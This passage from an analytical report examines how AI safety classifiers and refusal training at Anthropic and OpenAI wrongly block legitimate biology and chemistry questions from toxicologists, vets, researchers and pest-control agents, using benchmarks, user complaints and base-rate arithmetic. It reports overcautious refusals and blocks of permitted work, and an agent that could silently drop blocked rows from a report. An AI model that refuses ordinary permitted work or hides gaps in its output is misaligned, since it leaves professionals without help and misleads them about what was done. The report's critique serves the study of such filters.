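| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
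| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Most of that drop must come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps different rules, thresholds or traffic, because the older design refused only 0.073% once Anthropic had rebuilt it. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Its main advantages are that it needs less computation and resists attacks better, but the evidence on attacks is thin because the testers found only one serious weakness in the final system and 13 in the oldest.

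Anthropic ran the classifier on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, beginning on 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05%. That figure includes any harmful requests the classifier flagged correctly, so the false-positive rate across all traffic could be lower than 0.05%, but not higher.

The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage. Since the system flagged only 0.05% in the end, more than 99% of the conversations the probe found suspicious got through. But the probe also has a say in the final decision, because the final score is a weighted sum:

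final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the threshold is 0, the probe gives a harmless toxicology answer a score of 2, and the larger classifier gives it −1 (all three numbers are invented). The larger classifier alone would let the answer through, but the weighted sum of the two scores is 0.65, so the system blocks it. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the second stage may not fully correct that bias. Anthropic combined the probe and the larger classifier because they tend to make different mistakes, which makes the pair harder to attack.

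### How a low average can hide a high rate

A filter can have a low average block rate and still block one profession often. Suppose a filter blocks 500 of a million conversations, or 0.05%. If toxicologists have 1,000 of the million conversations and 200 of those are blocked, the filter blocks one in five of their conversations and 0.03% of everyone else's. The published average would be the same if the blocks were spread evenly and only one in 2,000 of toxicologists' conversations were blocked.

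If a group accounts for a share *s* of all conversations and the overall rate is *R*, the group's own rate can be as high as *R*/*s*. With an overall rate of 0.05%, a group with 1% of the traffic could have a rate of up to 5%, and a group with 0.1% could have a rate of up to 50%. For a group with less than 0.05% of the traffic, the overall rate sets no limit. Farm vets and fumigators are probably small groups on a general chatbot, so a low overall rate gives them little reassurance.

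The 2025 results show some of this unevenness. Anthropic ran the chemical filter on 1,000 harmless WildChat conversations about chemistry. The main model refused 3.6% of them, and the filter blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share it added on general traffic. These conversations are only a rough stand-in for professional toxicology, and Anthropic has since replaced the filter.

At a block rate of 3.4% per conversation, someone who has 20 chemistry conversations a week has a 50% chance of at least one block each week (1 − 0.966²⁰), assuming blocks occur independently. In practice they probably cluster by topic, so a chemist who works on organophosphates would see far more of them than one who works on paint.

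### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

The first step of OpenAI's two-step check uses fast classifiers that check only for a sensitive subject, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. OpenAI runs several of these classifiers on GPT-6 Astra, and a flag from any one sends the conversation to the safety reasoner. The classifiers will presumably flag nearly everything a toxicologist writes, but this affects the toxicologist only if the reasoner also flags the conversation.

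Wrong blocks therefore depend mostly on the reasoner and its list of threats. Some entries on that list are deliberately broad. OpenAI restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, scaling up a restricted process, and improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. A developer of poultry flu vaccines could easily need help troubleshooting a virus experiment. A feed laboratory that grows mould to obtain toxin for calibrating its tests could need help improving its method. If the reasoner blocks these requests, it is probably applying the rule as OpenAI intended.

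In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, much like Anthropic's probe. When one flags content, the answer pauses while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If that check correctly clears the content, the false positive causes only a short delay for the user.

Two measures of a monitor like this are recall, also called the detection rate, and precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. As a precaution, OpenAI activated its biological and chemical safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that can operate a computer. The reasoning monitor of that time had a recall of 84% on one test set. For Astra, OpenAI describes the reasoning monitor's performance as comparable to that on GPT-5.5. OpenAI builds its tests from borderline and high-risk cases, so neither result shows how often the monitor is right in everyday use.

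Precision in a test is a particularly poor guide to precision in real traffic, because it depends on how common harmful requests are. At the rates SecureBio measured for Astra, about 95% of blocks would be correct in a test where half the requests are harmful. If only ten requests in 10,000 are harmful, as assumed earlier, fewer than 2% of blocks would be correct. A company could therefore truthfully report high precision from a test even if almost all of the filter's blocks in daily use affect legitimate users.

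### Why the nuclear filter had an easier task

Anthropic's best published classifier result is for nuclear weapons. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct.

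All the errors in this test were missed harmful prompts. They made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. Anthropic says only that the test had "hundreds" of prompts. If it had 300, about 80 were harmless. With no false positives among those 80, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 4%, at 95% confidence.

The classifier produced false positives when Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, provided the context needed to identify them as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier still worked well overall, but gives no false-positive rate for real traffic.

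Harmful requests are probably harder to separate from legitimate ones in chemistry and biology than in nuclear physics. A nuclear weapon needs material that almost nobody handles at work, and running a reactor or treating a patient with radiation involves different tasks from designing a bomb. But a pest controller may use a fumigant that armies once used as a weapon, and a vaccine developer has to grow the virus. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, while people ask about illness, food, pets and gardens all the time, so the same false-positive rate would wrongly block far more conversations in biology.

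The gap between the nuclear classifier's results and those of the 2025 chemical filter partly reflects the choice of test questions. Anthropic says its artificial nuclear prompts were clear examples of harmful or harmless conversation, while the GPQA chemistry questions, 26% of which the chemical filter wrongly flagged, are difficult ones written by experts. The nuclear classifier also drew on a list of warning signs. A similar list from people who know both pesticides and chemical weapons might improve a chemical filter, although it could not distinguish a legitimate user from a malicious one when both need to do the same thing.

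### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training changes the main model. In broad outline, the company gives the model many prompts, scores its answers against a safety policy, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI draws its biology prompts for Astra from real conversations, artificial ones, and mixtures of the two that start from a threat scenario. Astra also reasons before it answers, which OpenAI says helps its models follow specific guidelines. Refusal training gives the model a tendency to answer in a certain way, with no separate score or threshold that an engineer could adjust after a complaint.

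A model trained like this can learn to react to words instead of intentions. Suppose the word "organophosphate" appears in 200 harmful training conversations and only 10 harmless ones. A model that treats the word as a sign of harm will be right about 95% of the time on those conversations, so training does little to correct it. Among real users the proportions are reversed, because most people who mention organophosphates have crops, livestock or a patient to treat. Any training set with many weapons scenarios and few farm questions will have this problem to some degree. Classifiers can learn to react to words for the same reason.

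An experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers* gives indirect evidence that refusal training teaches models only a coarse distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic built the same classifier from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the raw model, one trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one with further training to be helpful even when that meant doing harm. The raw model made the best classifier. Anthropic suggests that harmlessness training leaves biases, so that a model may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful. That is plausible, but the version with further helpfulness training also did worse than the raw model. Perhaps any extra training makes a model less adaptable, in which case the experiment reveals little about refusals.

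OpenAI's results show that stronger refusal training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On a fixed set of attacks that sought high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, both without the company's filters. In OpenAI's own test on harmless biology, the share of requests wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. The comparison overstates the gain in blocking attacks, because OpenAI chose attacks that were designed to defeat its earlier models, including Sol.

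But better training can reduce both kinds of error over time, even if a company gives up some of that progress when it decides to be stricter. GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3% of the harmless requests in the same test and handled severe and dual-use requests less safely than Astra. Astra is better than GPT-5.5 in both respects, though worse than Sol in one.

A company can also leave out most of this training for users it trusts. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a life-sciences model trained *not* to refuse the sophisticated biology questions that OpenAI trains its models for the general public to refuse. The model still declines malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI does not block the model's answers in real time, and relies mainly on limiting access to organisations it has vetted.

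### What a refusal can do that a block cannot

A classifier can only allow or block a text, even if the provider then passes the request to another model. The main model has more options. If a user asks how long a fumigated grain store must stay closed, the model could describe the symptoms of exposure, recommend a gas meter and the product label, and leave out the concentrations. It could also give the full answer with three paragraphs of warnings, or reply with a question about which product was used.

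Since GPT-5, OpenAI has used a training approach it calls safe-completions. Its main safety score for Astra measures whether a response contains anything the policy disallows, so a partial answer can score as well as a flat refusal. That answer may still not help the user. SecureBio's test counts a reply as a refusal if it does not really answer the question, however politely it is worded. Counting only explicit refusals would miss those replies and so make a model that hedges look more useful to a fumigator than it is.

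Stated context can influence both layers, because both read the conversation. The main model can do more with it, for example by giving a vet clinical detail that it would leave out for a pet owner. But an attacker can also claim to be a vet, so training has to limit how far such a claim can change the answer. Factors outside the conversation may also matter. OpenAI has trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary, under which it refuses a wider range of dual-use biology requests, and the company can switch this boundary on in high-risk situations. Two vets who send Astra the same question could therefore get different answers, depending on whether the stricter boundary is on.

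## What happens to a professional whose request is blocked

A blocked request can end in a polite refusal, a switch to a weaker model, a paused conversation, an unnoticed gap in a report or, at worst, a closed account. The outcome depends mostly on the company and on whether the user works in its own app or in other software built on its models. A refusal by the main model is an ordinary written reply in either case, but the results of a classifier block vary much more.

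### In the company's own app

If the feed toxicologist asks Fable 5 about the mould toxin and the biology classifier fires, the app runs the question on Opus 5 in the same conversation. It shows a notice that the model has changed and labels the answer as coming from Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on Opus until the user picks Fable again from the menu. Switching back may not last, because the original question is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again.

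Material that the user never typed can also trigger a model switch. Suppose a vet asks Claude to draft a letter to a farmer, and Claude's web search returns a page on how long anthrax spores survive in soil. That page could trigger the switch. Anthropic promises a notice that the model switched but does not say that the notice identifies the passage responsible, so the vet may not be able to tell whether the cause was the search result, an attached laboratory report or something in Claude's memory.

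Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it unchanged to a weaker model. This might suit a toxicologist who is comparing answers across many compounds and does not want to mix answers from models of different ability. If the weaker model's own safeguards also block the request, the user gets no answer.

A wrong block can also cost money. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. It then charges separately for the weaker model's answer, with a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into that model. Anthropic says it charges because this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and because biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.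 Toxicologists may still be paying for far more wrong blocks than the average user.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra automated check can delay a response, which then either continues or never appears. An earlier, June 2026 version of OpenAI's help page described a message offering to retry the request on a faster but less capable model. This resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that the user has to choose it.

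OpenAI and Anthropic both invite users to report mistakes. OpenAI asks people who are repeatedly blocked to send its support staff the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. Anthropic has a feedback button. Neither company says a report can get the blocked answer released, so reporting may help later users more than the professional who files the report.

### In software built on the models

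A vet or crop adviser may use a practice-management system or farm app that sends questions to a model in the background, without ever opening Claude or ChatGPT. On Anthropic's developer platform, automatic switching is off unless the developer configures it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request, the platform returns a response with the web's standard success code, 200, and a field giving "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. If the block came before any output, the response has no text.

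Because the refusal comes with a success code, monitoring software that counts errors will not register it, and a carelessly written app could show the vet a blank reply. In batches, which developers use to process many requests at once, a blocked item is also marked "succeeded", and the automatic retry on Anthropic's servers is not available.

Another field gives the policy area behind the block: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or a catch-all for other harms. Chemistry has no label, so a blocked question about a fumigant might be labeled biology or "general harms", or get no label. The label affects the bill, because Anthropic charges for early biology refusals but not for general ones. It can also affect whether the user gets an answer, because Anthropic recommends a fallback model for only some areas.

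The simplest way for developers to turn on fallback is to set the "fallbacks" parameter to "default" and add a header that enables the feature, which is still in beta. Anthropic's servers then retry a blocked request on the model the company recommends for that policy area. Developers can instead list up to three models to try in order, or run the retries from their own software. The smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, supports only retries run from the developer's software. Only a classifier block triggers the automatic retry, and if the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal.

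After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour if they also have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it avoids paying for a block that would probably happen again. It is not guaranteed, so a request may go to the stronger model sooner.

A block can also come partway through an answer. If the app displays text as the model writes it, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text, so a toxicology summary can contain text from two models. If the app waits for the complete answer, the fallback model starts over. Developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to build the fallback themselves. Anthropic advised them to detect the block and retry on the older Sonnet 4.

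OpenAI lets developers attach a code, called a safety identifier, to each of their users so that it can block one person, such as a single customer of a veterinary software company, without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI reserves such blocks for violations it is highly confident about, but its developer page says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a customer blocked by mistake may stay blocked. The page lists suspicious chemical activity as well as biology as grounds for restrictions, so this could affect people who work with pesticides.

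### An agent and fifty safety sheets

Blocks matter more when a model works through a long task alone. Suppose a pest-control firm has an agent read the safety sheets for fifty pesticides and build a table of protective equipment and first aid. Assume that each sheet has a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others (the 2% is invented). The chance of getting through all fifty without a block is

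0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent finishes without a false positive only about 36% of the time, even though the filter classifies about 98% of the sheets correctly. For a 90% chance of finishing without one, the false-positive rate per sheet would have to fall to about 0.2%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Sheets for similar products share hazard phrases and often an active ingredient, so a filter that blocks one may well block the others. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the biology software company LatchBio, offers some indirect support for this, though it did not test pesticide sheets. In its tests, models that refused more legitimate biology tasks also refused more of the disguised dangerous ones, and LatchBio suspects that both kinds of refusal depend on surface wording.

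The table compares four cases, assuming that the agent skips any sheet it cannot get an answer on and carries on with the rest.

| Assumption | Chance that no sheet is missing | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent blocks, no fallback | 36% | 1 |
| Ten groups of five similar sheets, each group blocked or passed together | 82% | 1 |
| All fifty blocked or passed together | 98% | 1 |
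| Independent blocks, and a fallback model that answers nine in ten blocked sheets | 90% | 0.1 |

Correlation makes runs with no losses more common but makes bad runs worse. The firm loses an average of one sheet per run in each of the first three cases, but in the third it usually loses none and occasionally loses all of them.

Correlation can also concentrate the blocks on particular firms. Suppose one firm in ten works mostly with fumigants and has a 20% block rate per sheet, while the other nine have none. The average is still 2%, but the fumigant firm would finish a run without a block only about once in 70,000 runs, while the others always would.

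A fallback helps only when the weaker model's filter allows a sheet that the first filter wrongly blocked. If both filters blocked the same sheets, the chance of a complete table would still be 36%. The fallback's answers may also be worse, although a model like Opus 5 can easily copy glove types and first-aid instructions from a safety sheet.

The effect of a block also depends on the agent's design. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*. An agent that stops at its first block would read 31 of the fifty sheets on average. With a fallback and sticky routing, it would read all fifty if the fallback model blocked none of them. The stronger model would still read only about 31 if the whole job ran as one conversation within the hour. Some agents also hand parts of a job to helper agents, and a fallback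 set for the main agent does not apply to model calls made inside its tools.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 treated science questions as biology or cybersecurity and switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of tasks.

The worst result for the pest-control firm may be a table that looks complete but has rows missing. A filter is more likely to block the sheet for a highly toxic fumigant than the one for an ant gel, so the missing rows would tend to be for the products where protective equipment matters most. An agent that reports "49 of 50 sheets read" and names the missing product does much less damage than one that leaves the row out without saying so.

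### What users have reported

The most detailed public complaint involving a poison is *Claude Research refuses to answer questions about cytotoxic mushrooms*, written in August 2025 by a user called posix_compliant. The user had asked Claude's research tool for the papers that first showed the mushroom *Amanita brunnescens* to be toxic to cells, and got an error message saying that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. When the user tried again in two steps, Claude agreed to discuss cytotoxicity in general, but the same error appeared once the user added that the question was about a particular mushroom.

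The word "cytotoxicity" alone was not enough to cause the block. The user wondered whether a rule on psychedelic mushrooms had caused it, and a commenter thought Anthropic might fear liability for people who eat wild mushrooms. A rule about toxins would explain the block just as well, and nobody in the discussion could check which explanation was right.

Bryson describes a similar problem with Google's Gemini in *When AI Rejects Your Questions*. Citing its guidelines, Gemini declined to answer whether anyone had published a paper on using digital microfluidics, which moves droplets around a chip, for electroporation, which uses electric pulses to open cells. Bryson had found a relevant paper in an analytical chemistry journal through Google Scholar. When Bryson challenged the refusal, Gemini gave a detailed account of how its filter had reacted to a combination of words. That account is weak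 evidence because a chatbot usually can't see how a separate filter works, and Bryson had already told Gemini that the refusal was a mistake.

Both users wanted published papers, so the blocks probably did little more than delay and annoy them. Some later complaints about OpenAI describe greater disruption. In July 2026 csernab wrote in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that since GPT-5.6, even debugging code and summarising results often produced a message that the content could not be shown. In a forum discussion from August and September, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an academic described leaving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline. It stopped with a biology warning, and the same warning appeared when the academic asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed.

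Others in that discussion had similar experiences. A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates, and received no answer. A diabetes researcher said GPT-6 Astra ran an extra check on every turn and occasionally blocked harmless requests. Someone else could not get a finished manuscript spell-checked, and an immunology doctoral student felt unable to use the model for half of their work. Several paid for their own accounts and had no obvious way to get wider access, which OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes as a tier for vetted organisations.

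The virologist blamed a crude filter that reacts to "virus" and "replication". That may be right, but OpenAI's checks also depend on an account's recent activity, so they might block a question from a virologist who has asked about viruses for months, even if a new user could get it answered. The diabetes researcher's constant checks may have the same cause. So the complaint could still be accurate even if someone else gets an answer to the acidity question. Anthropic also says it considers account trust signals on Opus 5 and 5.5.

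LatchBio quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration". He doesn't name a model, task or refusal in the remark, and he is a partner in LatchBio's benchmark project, so the quote supports little beyond the claim that some bioengineers find these tools frustrating.

The complaints about Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 are harder to interpret, because some may reflect a faulty release rather than a strict biology rule. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which draws on coverage in The Register, counts more than 30 reports that month about Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The blocked tasks included computational structural biology, but many had nothing to do with biology. One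 person in *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy* was building a web calculator and thought the block was plainly a bug. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, also noted both bugs and strange refusals at launch.

*My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question* describes a much heavier penalty. The user says OpenAI closed their account over a question to GPT-5.5 Pro and then rejected an appeal. Someone who replied offered to look into the case and said this should not happen if the question was harmless. Without the question's wording, it is impossible to tell whether it was. OpenAI says it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome, so a mistaken ban can remain after an appeal only if OpenAI makes the same mistake again.

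These complaints cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because people seldom post when a tool works and nobody knows how many similar questions the models answered on the same days. Most posts also leave out the full prompt, and even a complete prompt may omit a file or account history that contributed to the block. At best, the error messages show a subject, not the rule behind the block. Still, the complaints as a group have some basis. Silicon Canals reports that an Anthropic spokesperson admitted in June 2026 that the company had set Fable 5's safeguards too strictly.

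### The professions that have not complained

Almost all of the people who have publicly described blocked requests work in biomedical research or write software. Accounts from toxicologists, vets, agronomists and plant pathologists are very hard to find, and it is unclear whether poison centres or pest controllers have complained. The closest example in chemistry is a post called *I refuse those chains of retstruction of info*, by a hobbyist who studies reaction mechanisms and metallurgy and says ChatGPT's restrictions get in the way.

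Vets and farm advisers who have written about chatbots have focused more on the quality of the answers than on refusals. Plumb's, which publishes a veterinary drug reference and so competes with ChatGPT, faults it for an answer that used prednisone in a cat without mentioning that cats absorb and convert the drug unreliably, and for calculating a theophylline dose without asking which formulation the vet had. ChatGPT answered both questions, and Plumb's would have preferred more caution. In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four Extension scientists, who advise farmers on behalf of American universities, put typical weed-control questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and a specialist farm bot to test how well they answered.

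The filters may block people in these professions without prompting public complaints. The complaints above come from GitHub, Hacker News and OpenAI's developer forum, where programmers and computational biologists are common but pest controllers are presumably rare. A farm vet who gets a refusal between calls may look the dose up in a book instead. Someone using a farm app may see only a blank reply and blame the app. Where a fallback works well, a pest controller gets a decent answer from Opus 5 under a small notice and has little reason to post about it.

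## The Claude Fable 5 biology filter: a broad launch and a narrower rewrite

Vets and pest controllers have said little in public about blocked requests, so the best evidence on how a strict filter treats ordinary scientific questions comes from human medicine and school biology. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology. Outsiders measured the effect twice, and in early August Anthropic replaced the filter with a narrower one.

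### The launch

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, gives two reasons for blocking more. The company was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with very risky biological research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. It did better than software dedicated to protein tasks, despite having no specific training for this. Anthropic thought the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

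Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. Anthropic wanted a safe release as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It decided against holding the model back until the filter was more precise, which it later estimated would have taken weeks or months. The rewrite came eight weeks after the launch, so the delay might have been about that long.

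Biologists were better off with the early release than with a delay, during which they would have had no Fable 5 at all. They could keep using Opus 4.8 for biology and use Fable 5 for everything else. Those who lost out were mostly people who had moved their work to Fable 5 before finding out what it blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

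Anthropic's marketing made the disappointment worse. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the company promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery at launch and quickly faced a backlash when AI researchers learned that the model would reroute biology and chemistry questions. The drug-design results in the announcement came from Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which only a small group of vetted partners could use.

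Anthropic also said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes blocks for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model, and because it covers all users, it could be that low even if nearly all biology requests were blocked. The independent tester Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks in its general index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

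### Eight medical benchmarks

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, by Dominic Okonkwo and three colleagues, is the larger study. In July 2026 they ran Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions, four text-only and four with images, alongside Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They scored the responses against fixed answer keys and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

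| Benchmark | What it asks | Questions | Refusals by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnose a rare disease from symptoms | 1,122 | 1,115 (99.4%) |
| PathVQA | Interpret microscope images of tissue | 171 | 71 (41.5%) |
| PubMedQA | Answer from a research abstract | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) |
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 1,273 | 222 (17.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board questions | 2,450 | 305 (12.4%) |
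| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with images | 400 | 32 (8.0%) |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Interpret medical scans | 429 | None |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the three text exams and none of the RareBench cases. The paper's headline range of 8.0% to 99.4% excludes the two sets of scans, where Fable 5 apparently refused nothing, based on the refusal counts. An average over all eight sets would also be misleading, because more than half of the refusals were on RareBench.

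Of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused, 92.3% were from Step 1 of the licensing exam, which tests basic science such as physiology and pharmacology. Step 1 made up only 45.1% of the questions it answered. These figures imply that it refused about 30% of the basic-science questions but only 3% of the clinical ones. The specialist questions with images have their own category labels and showed almost the same split, with refusal rates of about 29% for basic science and 4% for the rest.

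If this pattern carries over to animals, a farm vet was more likely to get an answer about how to manage a poisoned calf than about how the antidote works. Some of the refused questions were about how drugs act on receptors, which is what explains why atropine helps after organophosphate poisoning. But nobody tested veterinary questions, and a question that names a pesticide may have been refused more often than any of these.

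RareBench doesn't fit the pattern. Each case lists a patient's symptoms and asks the model to name ten rare diseases that could explain them, which is clinical work. Fable 5 refused almost every case before writing anything. When the researchers reran the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt that no longer cast the model as a clinical decision system, it still refused 1,011.

The new wording may not account for all of the other 104, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. If the filter's decisions vary a little from run to run, some of those cases might have passed on a second attempt with the old wording. The paper mentions three cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue. Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

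The researchers tested five explanations for the RareBench refusals, including the length of the symptom list and mentions of early death, and found that the collection a case came from mattered most. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by severe childhood metabolic disorders. It refused 48.8% of a much smaller collection, in which nearly all the cases it answered involved adult autoimmune disease. The paper says these rates come from the original prompt, but the refusals add up to the second run's total of 1,011, so the rates describe which cases were still blocked on a second attempt.

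It is unclear why metabolic disorders would trigger a biological-weapons filter. The filter may be reacting to the many blood and urine chemicals named in their symptom lists, though this is untested. If so, it might also flag case notes from poison centres and veterinary laboratories, which are full of such names.

### Whether the fallback was on

Anthropic had said that Fable 5 would hand blocked questions to Opus 4.8, but the researchers found no sign of this. All 1,945 refusals came back labelled as Fable 5.

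A simpler explanation is that the fallback was off. The researchers used Anthropic's developer interface, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the fallback was off by default there at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators having to decide whether to use the fallback. The researchers' paper does not mention the setting when it describes its methods.

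If that is right, the refusal rates measure how often the filter fired but overstate what users of the Claude app lost. On MedQA, Fable 5 got 79.7% of all questions right when refusals counted as failures, and 96.6% of the questions it answered. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%. If Opus had answered the refused questions about as well as the others, the combined score would have been around 96%, and a student using the app would hardly have noticed the difference. The loss would have been larger on the harder specialist questions in text form, where Fable 5 was right on 66.1% of those it answered and Opus 4.8 was right on 52.7% overall.

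The researchers were also puzzled that a filter for dangerous biology would stop routine exam questions, because they had taken the virus-shell test as a guide to what the filter covered. But the launch announcement says that Fable 5 would fall back on *most* biology and chemistry requests, so refusing a physiology question was within the stated policy. Under such a broad policy, it is surprising that Fable 5 answered 97% of the clinical licensing questions. The filter seems to have treated clinical medicine as largely separate from biology.

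### A probe with 120 exam questions

The other measurement is small and anonymous. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The tester asked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each question once through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them (36%).

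| Subject | Blocked by the Fable 5 filter |
|---|---|
| School mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The 36% overall rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. The total includes 45 questions unrelated to biology or chemistry, and 15 on virology, which the filter was meant to catch. Adding more philosophy questions would have lowered the rate. The rate for ordinary biology, chemistry and medicine is more useful. The filter blocked 32 of those 45 questions, or 71%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 82%, assuming the first 15 questions in each subject are typical.

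The probe is too small to support the claim that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. If the filter treated the two subjects identically, a gap at least as large as 15 against 11 would appear about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.10). The filter did block questions outside virology, including one about natural selection in giraffes.

One of the blocked chemistry questions was about how many phases, such as solid, liquid and gas, can exist together in a mixture of three components. Someone formulating a pesticide that must not separate in the drum relies on the rule that answers this question. Neither measurement includes an example much closer to agriculture.

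The tester warns that the results may not hold over time, because Anthropic can retune the filter without changing the model. The tester also ran the test through a coding tool that adds its own instructions, which the filter also checks. Blocked requests returned an error message and no answer from Opus. The tester notes that such an error can stop a larger job that depends on the request.

Differences between the questions may explain why the 71% is far above the 17% on MedQA. The MMLU questions are mostly short and purely scientific, while more than half of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 answered were clinical. Even MedQA's basic-science questions often include a story about a patient, which may have made them look more like medicine than biology. Different test dates and software could also have contributed.

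### The August rewrite

Anthropic replaced the filter in early August. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It had then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products combined.

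Anthropic illustrated the change with a diagram that orders requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. At launch, the filter's line was far towards the harmless end. The new line is closer to the dual-use requests, so the safety margin is narrower, though some very low-risk requests still fall within it.

Narrowing a filter like this normally lets more harmful requests through, unless the classifier also gets better at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Anthropic says it improved the classifier in this way and checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rate for either version. The rewrite may have reduced security slightly or not at all, and the 85% figure is compatible with both.

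The 85% figure also doesn't show how many harmless questions the filter still blocks, because that depends on how many it blocked at launch. If the launch filter blocked 71% of ordinary science questions, as in the MMLU probe, an 85% cut would leave about 11% blocked. Starting from the 17% on MedQA, it would leave less than 3%. Both estimates assume that the cut was the same for every kind of question, which is unlikely because Anthropic wrote exceptions for particular uses. Someone could measure the remaining rate directly by rerunning the same benchmarks on the new filter.

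Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August, it described a fall in biology-related fallbacks in general. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes a fall in how often harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine trigger the safeguards. The difference matters to a toxicologist. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were dual-use requests that the new filter still blocks (both numbers are invented).

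| | Launch filter | An 85% cut in all fallbacks | An 85% cut in harmless fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 900 | 50 | 135 |
| Dual-use requests | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 235 |
| Dual-use share of the total | 10% | 67% | 43% |

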